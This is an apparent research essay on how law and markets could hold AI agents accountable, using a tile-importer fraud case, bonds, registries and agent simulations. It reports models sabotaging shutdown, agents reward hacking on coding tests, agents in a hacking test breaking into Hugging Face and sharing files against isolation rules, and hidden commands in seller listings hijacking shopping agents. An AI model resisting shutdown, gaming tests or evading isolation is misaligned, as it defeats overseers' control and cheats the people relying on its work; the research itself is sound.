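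Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that earns $150 million a month until an equally good open model appears, and nothing afterwards. A seven-month lead brings in $1.05 billion, just enough to cover the cost, while a three-month lead loses $550 million. Real customers don't all switch at once, so the seller's revenue also depends heavily on what it offers besides the weights.

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when a product is easy to copy, the profits often go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it. EMI, a British company, invented the CT scanner, but General Electric had the sales and service network that hospitals relied on and soon took over the market. Red Hat sold support for the Linux operating system, which anyone may copy, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019.

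In AI, the scarce things include chips, electricity and customers' trust. Computing power used to answer one person's question cannot answer another's at the same time, so every running copy of a model, including the copies an agent makes of itself, needs its own share. Trust is also hard to copy. A hospital that lets a model read patients' records wants a supplier it can sue, which it does not get by downloading free weights.

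Property in AI will therefore probably depend more on data centres and customer relationships than on legal claims to files. That property would be fairly secure but in fewer hands, because a start-up can download good weights for free and still lack the chips to run them. Governments could also tax, regulate or seize it more easily, because weights are as easy to smuggle as the Congolese miners' gold, while a data centre that uses as much power as a city is even harder to hide than coltan.

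## What a legal order for AI agents would need

An AI agent is mostly files, so its operator can copy it, rename the copy and delete the original within minutes. Suppose a small tile importer lets an AI agent do its buying, and the agent pays another company's agent $1,000 in advance for a survey of tile prices in ten countries, due that evening. Suppose also that producing the survey would cost the seller $800 in computing and data fees. The survey never arrives. The seller's operator keeps the money, deletes the agent and by midnight has an identical copy taking orders under a new name.

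If a shopkeeper did this, the importer would know whom to sue, a judge would rule, and a bailiff could seize the shopkeeper's stock. Other traders would hear about it. The law would also forbid the importer to break into the shop and take the money back. Lawyers, economists and engineers have proposed ways to do each of these jobs among AI agents, and the importer's $1,000 is a simple case for testing their proposals.

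### Punishing a copy

Courts punish people by taking their money or their freedom, which works because a person has one body and cannot leave it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how AI agents differ. Copies of a model divide a task and vanish when it is done. Agents from several companies work as one team. A long-running agent can receive new weights, instructions and memories until little of the original remains.

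Arbel and colleagues call for two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action to the human or firm behind the agent. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with steady goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever misbehaved. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always takes the blame, whichever of them did wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess while Betty keeps what she stole. The law would have to treat the first pair as two agents and the second as one, and copies of an AI agent could resemble either.

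A little evidence suggests that deletion is a weaker threat to an AI agent that has copies elsewhere. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down. The model did this less often when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. These results come from changing the wording of an artificial test, so they prove little.

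In the importer's case, the operator chose to cheat, so holding the operator liable is enough. Thick identity matters when an agent misbehaves against its operator's wishes. Arbel and colleagues liken holding only operators liable to a rule that would punish Walmart, but never the employee, for a murder the employee committed, even though the employee is best placed to prevent it. This comparison assumes that agents weigh penalties roughly as employees do, which researchers have only begun to test in simulated markets.

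### Somebody to sue

The importer would already have a claim in many countries. Nearly every American state has a law, based on a 1999 model law, that lets software agents form a binding contract even if no person looked at it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A seller who takes the money and doesn't deliver has broken the contract, even if he was careful. So the operator owes the importer $1,000, and starting a fresh copy of the agent does not cancel the debt. The importer's difficulty is finding the operator, because an agent's name may lead only to an account number.

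Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that governments had to invent legal identity for people too. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its subjects to tax them. AI agents have no comparable system. Governments could require anyone whose agent makes contracts to register it under the name of a human or firm that is responsible for everything it does.

Registration need not make anyone's name public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities trace a driver. Their agent ID would also carry certificates, for instance about which tools the agent can use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate ID for every running copy, so that investigators can tell identical agents apart. It also advises companies to decide in advance which role is responsible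 for what. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which every registered agent would need a legal person behind it. An agent cut off from its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired, or sooner if it stopped reporting back.

Under such rules the seller's new copy would need its own credential, and the registry would show that it belonged to the same company. The importer could find the operator and sue. But the rules would fail against an operator who registered under someone else's name, and few firms would sue over $1,000 in a foreign court.

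Hadfield and Koh see a further problem when an agent does something its operator never intended. Suppose the seller's agent, looking for cheap data, breaks into a third company's database. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and an employer is normally liable only for acts within the authority he gave or seemed to give. Somebody who tells an agent to make $1 million has set hardly any limits on its authority. If he is liable for everything the agent does, cautious people will avoid using agents, and if he is liable only for what he could foresee, the third company bears its own loss.

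Arbel and colleagues think registration would have to be compulsory. A buyer can insist on registered agents, but a pedestrian hit by a car cannot choose which agent was driving it. Some buyers, such as customers for stolen goods, also prefer not to know who is selling. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require businesses to check agents' credentials, as banks must check who their customers are.

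### A record that outlasts the name

The merchants' boycott in Milgrom and colleagues' model works only if the cheat keeps the same name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when traders can freely take new names, they do well to distrust every newcomer until he has built some reputation, which harms honest newcomers as well as cheats.

ERC-8004, a system for recording agents' reputations, has been running on Ethereum since January 2026. Operators register their agents, other agents leave feedback, and an agent can ask for an independent check of its work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the system on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. Faked reputations were widespread, and a single review was enough to create one, at a cost of between $0.0027 and $0.055.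 More than 98 percent of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026). The seller's operator could therefore buy 20 positive reviews for his new agent for about a dollar, even on the most expensive of the three blockchains.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends tying feedback to a transaction that others can verify and grouping reviewers whose money comes from the same source. This would help, but an operator could still use a wallet that looked independent to pay his own agent for a worthless task. *AgentValve* starts from how much honest agents are willing to trust one another. An operator who created a thousand fake agents could not raise the total trust that honest agents had extended to the group.

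*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, cryptographic signatures stop a stranger from posing as a registered agent. They do not stop the agent's operator from registering a hundred new agents, which only the cost of registration discourages.

A permanent record also has drawbacks. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should blacklist an agent forever, and cite theoretical work in which erasing some records leaves traders better off. If the record is attached to the operator, it remains when the agent is copied, but the operator may then take the blame for a defect in a model that another company built.

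### Something to seize

Hadfield and Koh's other option is to make the agent a legal person, with assets of its own that a court could seize. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that the law can assemble as needed, and uses the ship as a model for an agent without an owner. Under maritime law, a creditor who cannot reach the shipowner can often have a court seize and sell the ship.

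Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Whoever holds its secret digital key could spend its money and sign its contracts. The key holder could also give other AIs limited permissions, so that one may spend up to $100 and another may only read files. Anything signed with a valid permission would count as the company's act, so an A-corp could not blame a rogue assistant. The argument for A-corps is practical and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

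They expect A-corps to turn into thick identities without anyone having to define one. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the key holder will share control only with AIs whose goals it trusts. An A-corp that shares control carelessly will waste its assets and go bankrupt. But, as in Alchian's account of firms, this selection favours whatever is profitable. An A-corp that cheats and keeps the proceeds will survive as easily as an honest one, so the scheme still depends on courts that catch cheats.

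Suppose the seller is an A-corp into which its owner put $50. It takes the importer's $1,000, pays the money out to the owner the same day and closes. The importer sues and wins, but the company has no money left to pay. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so this owner could normally lose only the $50. Courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or hides a fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want judges to do so readily in these cases. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

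The registry would record the owner of every A-corp, but Arbel and colleagues suggest that customers would ordinarily see only the company's credential, as a shop sees a valid credit card, while investigators could find out who owned it. Customers would then not know whether a new A-corp's owner had emptied a previous one of its assets. Showing them the number of unpaid judgments against each owner, without the name, would fix this.

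### How large a bond

The seller could instead deposit money that it loses if it cheats. Let *c* be what the operator saves by not delivering, *B* the bond, *f* the share of it he forfeits and *p* the chance that he is caught and loses the case. If his name is worth nothing to him, the bond makes cheating unprofitable when *pfB* > *c*, which means

*B* > *c*/(*pf*).

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents on a blockchain, assumes that the system catches 80.5 percent of cheats and that each forfeits 33 percent of his deposit. The deposit then has to be about 3.8 times the gain from cheating. In the importer's case, the operator saved $800:

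| Chance that he loses the case | Bond if he forfeits all of it | Bond if he forfeits 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $842 | $2,552 |
| 80.5% | $994 | $3,011 |
| 50% | $1,600 | $4,848 |
| 10% | $8,000 | $24,242 |

With *AgentCity*'s figures, $994 of a $3,011 bond is forfeited, so the importer would get nearly all of its money back if that share went to the victim. The paper's assumptions about detection are guesses, and the multiplier varies from 3.35 to 4.81 across the range it considers. The Peraire-Bueno brothers' deposits on Ethereum were far smaller than any bond the table implies.

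The bond also has to cover every order the operator has open. If copies of his agent take 100 orders backed by one $3,011 bond, he saves $80,000 by cheating all the customers at once. A separate bond for each order solves this but ties up about $300,000. At 10 percent annual interest, locking up $3,000 for a 90-day dispute costs $74, more than a third of the $200 he earns on an honest survey, while locking it up for a day costs 82 cents. Slow rulings therefore make honest trade much more expensive and favour sellers who already have capital.

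Operators can also try to get around a bond by splitting it among several agents. If the rules forgave the first $500 of each agent's penalty, an operator could spread his $3,000 over six agents and lose nothing. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) studies systems in which people pledge one deposit to several services at once. To prevent splitting, the penalty must depend only on the total deposit. But when the services pay differently, an attacker may still gain by keeping a little of his deposit out of the attack. The paper proves that no penalty rule meeting its basic requirements prevents both tactics in every situation.

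*AgentCity* adds a registration deposit of 10 percent of the job's value, so an operator would have to tie up the full value to register ten fake agents. But he gets the money back if nobody catches him, so ten fakes on a $10,000 job lasting a month would cost him about $83 in interest.

### Judges that keep up

A court needs months to rule on a missing survey, while the seller's agent can take thousands of orders in a day. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that people cannot usefully sue, jail or shame an agent, and that a smart contract should handle both judgment and enforcement. The buyer's agent would put the $1,000 into the contract, to be released on proof that the seller had done the work. Xu wants agents to trade without any human sponsor, so a victim could recover only the money in the contract.

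Escrow of this kind fully solves the problem of the fresh copy when a program can check the work, because a seller who doesn't deliver isn't paid. It works less well for a price survey, because software can confirm that a file with figures for ten countries has arrived, but not whether the seller's agent made them up.

Somebody then has to judge quality. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which one agent plans a job, carries it out and judges its own work. He would give rule-making, execution and judging to separate agents, and the judges would check each result before its release. An agent that cheated would lose part of its deposit, as in *AgentCity*. Ruan's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and he works for the NetX Foundation, whose token would run the system. The separation is also weaker if the worker and the judge run on the same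 model, because an invented price that looks plausible to one may look plausible to the other.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes limiting the damage by letting agents trade in a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the human one. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people would have to set the limits in advance. A sandbox could, for example, keep a seller's earnings inside for a week and refund the importer from them. But a sealed sandbox would be useless to people, and whoever controlled the exits would have a monopoly like a rollup operator's.

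Chan and colleagues suggest rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions after a mistake or fraud. A rollback could return the $1,000 only while the money was still in a system that allowed rollbacks.

The importer's agent might also try to recover the money itself by breaking into the seller's account or flooding its servers. Most countries' computer crime laws forbid this, even to recover one's own money. But two agents could exchange a hundred attacks before anybody noticed, so a rule like Frederick II's three days' notice would not help. Chan and colleagues propose software that lets a person step in before an agent acts, and separate channels for agents' traffic, so that a website could block hostile agents without blocking its customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that every participating system refuse any agent without a valid credential. This resembles Icelandic outlawry, and it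 too works only if enough others take part.

### Making the copy an heir

Most of these proposals fit agents into human institutions, such as the company or the bond. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that human institutions are a small sample of those possible. These institutions developed among people, who cannot copy their skills and who each remain one person for life. A contract for services therefore assumes that the same party has the skill, owes the work, carries the liability and receives the payment. With software agents, designers can assign each of these to a different party.

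One simulation included 16 agents that planned routes, an exact copy of each, eight customers and 64 tasks, with the same copying repeated under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy became a new supplier that owed its own work and earned its own pay. Under the second, copying created no new participant. The owner licensed the skill to a temporary program that had no account and disappeared after one task, and the owner took the payment. Under the third, the copy inherited the original's commitments but not its money, and the family of copies jointly owed each task assigned to the family. The agents did the same work at the same times in all three runs.

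Under the first rule, the new copy owes the importer nothing. Under the second, the duty belonged to a program that no longer exists. Under the third, the new copy still owes the survey, although the $1,000 stayed with the original. Inheritance is the most direct answer to the operator's trick, but it needs a registry of which agent came from which, since thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same weights.

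The simulation cannot show whether the heirs would deliver. Every task succeeded, and customers' money was held in reserve until a check confirmed the work, so no seller could take payment in advance. Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that the simulation provides no evidence about incentives. They also allow that a careful search for institutions might keep leading back to familiar ones, which would suggest that these suit more than just humans.

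### What was in place by late 2026

Systems that let agents pay are more developed than systems that hold agents accountable. Coinbase's x402 protocol, released in 2025, lets a program pay for a web page or a piece of data in digital dollars. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, records the user's instructions in a signed "mandate", which helps settle whether an agent exceeded them. Visa introduced a way for shops to tell approved shopping agents from other bots.

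Public standards for AI agents are voluntary. In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework asking companies to limit what their agents can reach, link each agent's identity to somebody responsible and require human approval at important steps. In February the American standards institute, NIST, started an initiative on standards for agents, and one of its centres asked for comments on adapting existing methods of identifying users and software for agents.

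Liability law has changed unevenly. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under these rules for injury and for damage to property or data, but a firm that paid for a missing survey would have to rely on contract law. Since January 2026, companies that develop or use an AI system have been unable to defend themselves in California by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, which leaves Hadfield and Koh's problem unsolved. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, though a company with human owners might still qualify as an A-corp.

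In late 2026, the importer would have been best protected if its agent had paid by credit card. It could then have disputed the charge, and the card network would have taken the $1,000 back from the seller's bank. The bank bears the loss if the seller has disappeared, so it checks sellers before accepting them and often holds back part of a risky seller's income for months, much like a bond. No bank bears that loss when an agent pays in digital dollars through x402, so the importer would be protected only by whatever escrow or bond it had asked for beforehand.

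## How AI agents behave with and without enforcement

A bond deters the tile seller's operator because he can work out that cheating would cost him more than it brings in. It would deter an agent that cheats on its own initiative only if the agent also responds to penalties. Researchers study this by giving language models property and a choice of actions, then counting how often they take from others. Few of these experiments vary enforcement, and those that do usually change something else as well.

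### Nine farmers and a ruler

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, built a village of nine agents, all running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations behind those of 2026. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. A victim could fight back or concede. Conceding permanently let the robber take from the victim at will, in return for protection against other robbers.

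In all four runs with the standard settings, the agents ended up submitting to a single ruler. Dai and colleagues compared this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people submit to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. Across 85 runs, most of them with altered settings, robbery made up 39 percent of actions before all the agents had submitted and 4 percent afterwards. Farming rose from 48 to 74 percent and trade from 13 to 23 percent. Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to accept a ruler, probably because they kept forgetting the fights they had lost.

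The ruler's protection may explain less of this than the figures suggest. The researchers told the agents they were self-centred and unrestrained by ethics, so the early robbery is unsurprising. They also told the agents that robbing a subordinate brings no fame, which took away much of a ruler's reason to rob once everyone had submitted. The researchers compared earlier and later days of the same runs, so other changes over time could account for part of the difference.

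### A ban and a fine

A better design runs the same market several times under different rules. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) did this in *Institutional AI* with two firms, each run by an agent, that sold the same two goods and chose how much of each to produce. The firms compete if both sell both goods, but if each quietly leaves one good to the other, each becomes the only seller of a good and can charge more. The extra profit is a rent that customers pay because a rival has stayed away, even though nobody steals. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that language models divide markets this way without being told to.

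The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs under each set of rules. The first set had no rule against dividing the market. The second included a written ban in the agents' instructions. Under the third, software monitored output and market shares and punished firms that seemed to be colluding, first with a warning, then with fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit. It could eventually suspend a firm.

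| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% |
| Written ban | 44% | 69% |
| Detection, warnings and fines | 6% | 24% |

The written ban gave the firms no reason to expect one another to obey it, and it had almost no effect. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded somewhat more under the ban than without it. The fines rest on the same reasoning as the bond for the tile survey, and should stop collusion once the expected loss from fines exceeds the extra profit from colluding.

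The threat of fines did not fully deter the agents. The software issued 427 fines and acted against a firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It also sent the agents a notice every round with their current standing, the penalties and advice on how to recover. Separating the effect of the penalties from that of the notices would require a version with notices but no fines. Because the software looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, both would have missed firms that kept prices high without those patterns.

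*Law in Silico* (2025) varied what agents believed about punishment. The agents played citizens of a country and decided whether to commit crimes in three scenarios. Agents told that people rarely got into trouble for a crime committed it far more often than agents told nothing about punishment. Crime fell as the stated consequences grew more serious, and it stopped completely when serious consequences were described as likely. Deterrence predicts this pattern, but the descriptions changed both the likelihood and the severity of punishment at once. An agent playing a citizen may also be reporting what it expects a person to do, not what it would do itself.

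Enforcement does not always prevent rule-breaking in simulations. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a plan for building simulated economies, describes a 2025 experiment by Lazebnik and Shami in which tax evasion emerged among language-model agents even though an enforcer was learning to respond to them.

### Agents that can punish one another

Agents can also enforce a rule themselves, as neighbours did in medieval Iceland. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a game in which each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. If all seven put in everything, each gets 32. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six put in theirs gets 47.4, which is 15.4 more, at the others' expense.

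Before each round, the agents chose between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members could spend a token to take 3 tokens away from another member or to give another member 1. If six contributors each spent one token to punish a free rider, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained by not contributing.

The table shows some of the results. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, and the human share in the punishing group is for the final rounds.

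| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group that could punish | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
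| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded. Llama and GPT-4o cooperated but almost never punished anyone, so the threat of punishment may have had little effect on them. The o1 models, which reason at length before answering, free-rode much more often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily bring cooperation and may undermine it. Their results for o3-mini are less clear, because its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, but free riding was also most common at high effort.

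We can't tell from the game how much punishment helps, because the agents chose their own group. A model that would have cooperated anyway may prefer the group with punishment. Assigning agents to the groups at random would solve this. In GovSim, a 2024 experiment cited in the study, agents drew on a shared resource, and the smaller models consistently used it up.

### Cheating on the test

By 2026 agents were doing a lot of paid programming, and some took credit for work they had not done. A coding agent usually has to pass automatic tests. It can write code that solves the problem, or code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, which researchers call reward hacking. As with a tile survey that reports made-up prices, the customer pays for something that only looks finished.

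In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each coding problem included a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a record of everyone's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Most of the rise came from one added sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

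Of the agents that saw in the record that a teammate had cheated successfully, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Alchian described this imitation among firms, and here it happened within a few rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

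When Vaid also changed the cheat's label to say that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The cheaters faced no consequence beyond rejection, so these experiments test disapproval, not a penalty. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two.

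Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *CheatBench* (2026), which compared nine agents on several kinds of task, found that agents that rarely cheated on one kind could cheat often on another. Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating in many cases but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less.

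Agents also broke rules outside simulations. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they had been exchanging messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. According to METR, they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

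The agents therefore took something when taking it could help their score, as in the programming experiments. Vaid's results suggest one reason why so many joined, but nobody tested it by varying what the 1,200 agents had seen. The attack is also weak evidence about how agents would behave in an economy, because these agents were not buying or selling, owned nothing they could lose, and faced no settled penalty for a break-in.

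### Markets with nobody in charge

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market without enforcement. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, had up to 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and up to 300 sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors, and ran each experiment five times. The shopping agents searched, asked questions and paid. When the researchers gave them the three best sellers for each request, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers.

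To test for fraud, the researchers wrote false claims into some sellers' descriptions, such as invented awards or a warning that rivals had poisoned their customers, and hid commands to choose that seller in others. These tricks often fooled GPT-4o and two smaller open models, and the hidden commands frequently won the fraudulent seller every payment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never paid it. Because the researchers wrote the lies, the experiment measures how well buyers resist fraud, not how often sellers would commit it. The market also had no reviews, refunds or repeat customers, so a lying seller lost no future business.

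Speed mattered even more than honesty. All the models chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A real market of such agents would push sellers to compete on speed, as traders do over microseconds.

Secure property did not stop agents from seeking privileges. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 small worlds for 25 days, each with six agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent needed energy to keep running and earned it by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. The software kept every account and gave the agents no way to steal.

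In a trial world without paid work, the agents talked and chose leaders but never gave one another energy. In the first 12 worlds with paid work, they made 86 energy transfers, some of them loans, and about 30 of these kept an agent going when it was about to run out.

The agents elected a leader in all 12 of these worlds. In six of them the leader assigned the puzzles, and in the other six the software assigned them at random. Leaders who controlled the work gave themselves more of it, and inequality rose by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some agents sold their votes for a promise of work. But the leaders left fewer days without assignments, and the longest that any agent went without work was shorter. Their position resembles the licences that keep the peace in a limited-access order, although no agent in these worlds could have started a war. With only six worlds in each group, the effect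 on inequality just met the standard that Zhang and Shang had set in advance.

### Agents that repeat what people wrote

Language models learn from human-written text, including Hobbes and centuries of argument about him, so when a simulated village ends up under a sovereign, the models may be repeating a familiar story. *Law in Silico* reports a possible example, in which agents that the researchers described as religious committed fewer simulated crimes. The models may have learned that link from what people write about religion, whether or not it is true.

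Researchers can test whether agents respond to consequences or to wording by keeping the payoffs and changing the description. When Zhang and Shang replaced political words with neutral symbols in four worlds, the agents still competed for office. Removing an instruction to survive also changed little. But when agents no longer needed energy to keep running, transfers fell from 41 to 1. Those agents responded to consequences more than to wording. By contrast, *CheatBench* found that wording mattered a lot in a chess task. Replacing one sentence, which had asked agents to beat the best chess programs, sharply reduced cheating. Wording probably matters more when the instructions seem to show what the person setting the task wants.

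Results from one model may also not carry over to another. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) gave 100 agents control of the shops and wages in a simulated Nepalese tourist district, over 91 runs. Swapping the underlying model changed every outcome measured. Deleting the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any of them, although memory had mattered a great deal in the village of nine farmers.

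The town's agents also responded weakly to financial incentives. When tourist demand rose twelvefold, the businesses' revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly moved, and the agents changed the prices of only 0.3 percent of nearly 4,000 menu items. Agents that respond so little to a change that large might also ignore a modest fine.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no experiment has yet created a full society of agents. They say such a society needs many agents that have their own goals, share rules, decide freely and interact over a long time, and they find that each existing system lacks at least one of these features. Most simulations also leave out selection. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* notes that the language model is usually fixed, so agents cannot carry new skills forward. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, an agent without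 energy stopped, but a rich one could not copy itself.

### A cleaner test

A direct test of deterrence would let several dozen agents either work for pay or take what others had earned. Only the expected penalty for theft would change between runs, and the instructions would not mention honesty. Suppose a round of work earns 4 and a theft brings in 6. An agent that weighs gains against losses should stop stealing once the expected penalty passes 2. If it does not mind risk, a rare large fine should work as well as a small certain one with the same expected value.

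If theft stopped as soon as the instructions mentioned any fine, even one of 0.1, the agents would be reacting to the hint of disapproval rather than the cost. Calling the same charges "fees" would also test this. The researchers would need to collect the fines, because agents may learn to ignore a threat that nobody carries out. Starting some runs with many thieves and others with few would show whether agents get stuck in robbery, as the villagers did beyond their tipping point.

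Another version could copy the richest agents after each round and delete the poorest. Theft could then spread even if no agent changed its behaviour, so a penalty that worked in the first version might be too small in this one.

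## Who would enforce the rules, and whether human property would survive

A fine deters a thieving agent only if somebody collects it, and the collector needs a reason to keep collecting it. Successful enforcers in the past usually gained from the order they kept. In Olson's account, a ruler protected farmers because he taxed their harvests, and the English Parliament after 1688 protected property because its members owned much of it. If AI companies come to earn most of a country's income with few workers, it is less obvious who would gain by protecting what ordinary people own.

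The mill would sell for 100 and paid its ruler 10 a year in tax. A ruler with a long reign ahead left it with the miller because seizing it would end the taxes. If an AI company could run the mill just as well, the ruler could seize it, sell it to the company for 100 and still collect 10 a year, however long he reigned. The miller's only remaining protection is that the company may expect to lose the mill in the same way, and so pay little for it.

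The risk to human property depends less on AI's share of the economy than on how much tax the state gains by protecting people. If people earn as much as before while AI companies earn twenty times more, a court that protects people still brings in as much extra tax as it used to. People's property is in danger when their work stops bringing in tax revenue, or when somebody else would pay more tax on the land and electricity people use.

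### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI with one funded by oil. A government with oil wells can neglect schools and courts without losing much revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect governments to come to depend on AI companies much as oil states depend on oil. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to manage it.

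The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan had taken power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. Norway did better than either country because it was a working democracy with honest officials before it found oil.

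Oil money therefore lets a ruler neglect his people but does not make him do so. Researchers disagree about how often it has this effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, oil did not generally keep dictators in power. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, much of AI's effect on democracy depends on whether governments or companies keep the profits from it.

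Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, so he cannot treat the people they come from too badly. They expect governments and companies to replace people with machines one task at a time, because machines are cheaper and rivals are using them. No AI system has to plan a takeover for this to happen. At first, people might grow richer while losing influence. Later, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, which could ruin a tenant without savings even if nobody broke a law.

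In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats a collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption. That is a large assumption, because people who are losing their incomes can still vote for a government that would interrupt AI progress.

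### A law shared with the strong

Retired people produce little and could not fight off the young, but the young do not rob them. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live among far more capable machines on similar terms. He compared deciding which robots to want with choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner cares less about whether the locals share her values than about whether they leave her savings alone. Hanson expected that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people's savings would buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a rich world.

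*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains why the strong would obey that law. A majority that wants to rob a minority has to organize, and a minority with friends and customers everywhere will hear of the plan and suggest other victims. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organize, so every other owner has to worry about being next.

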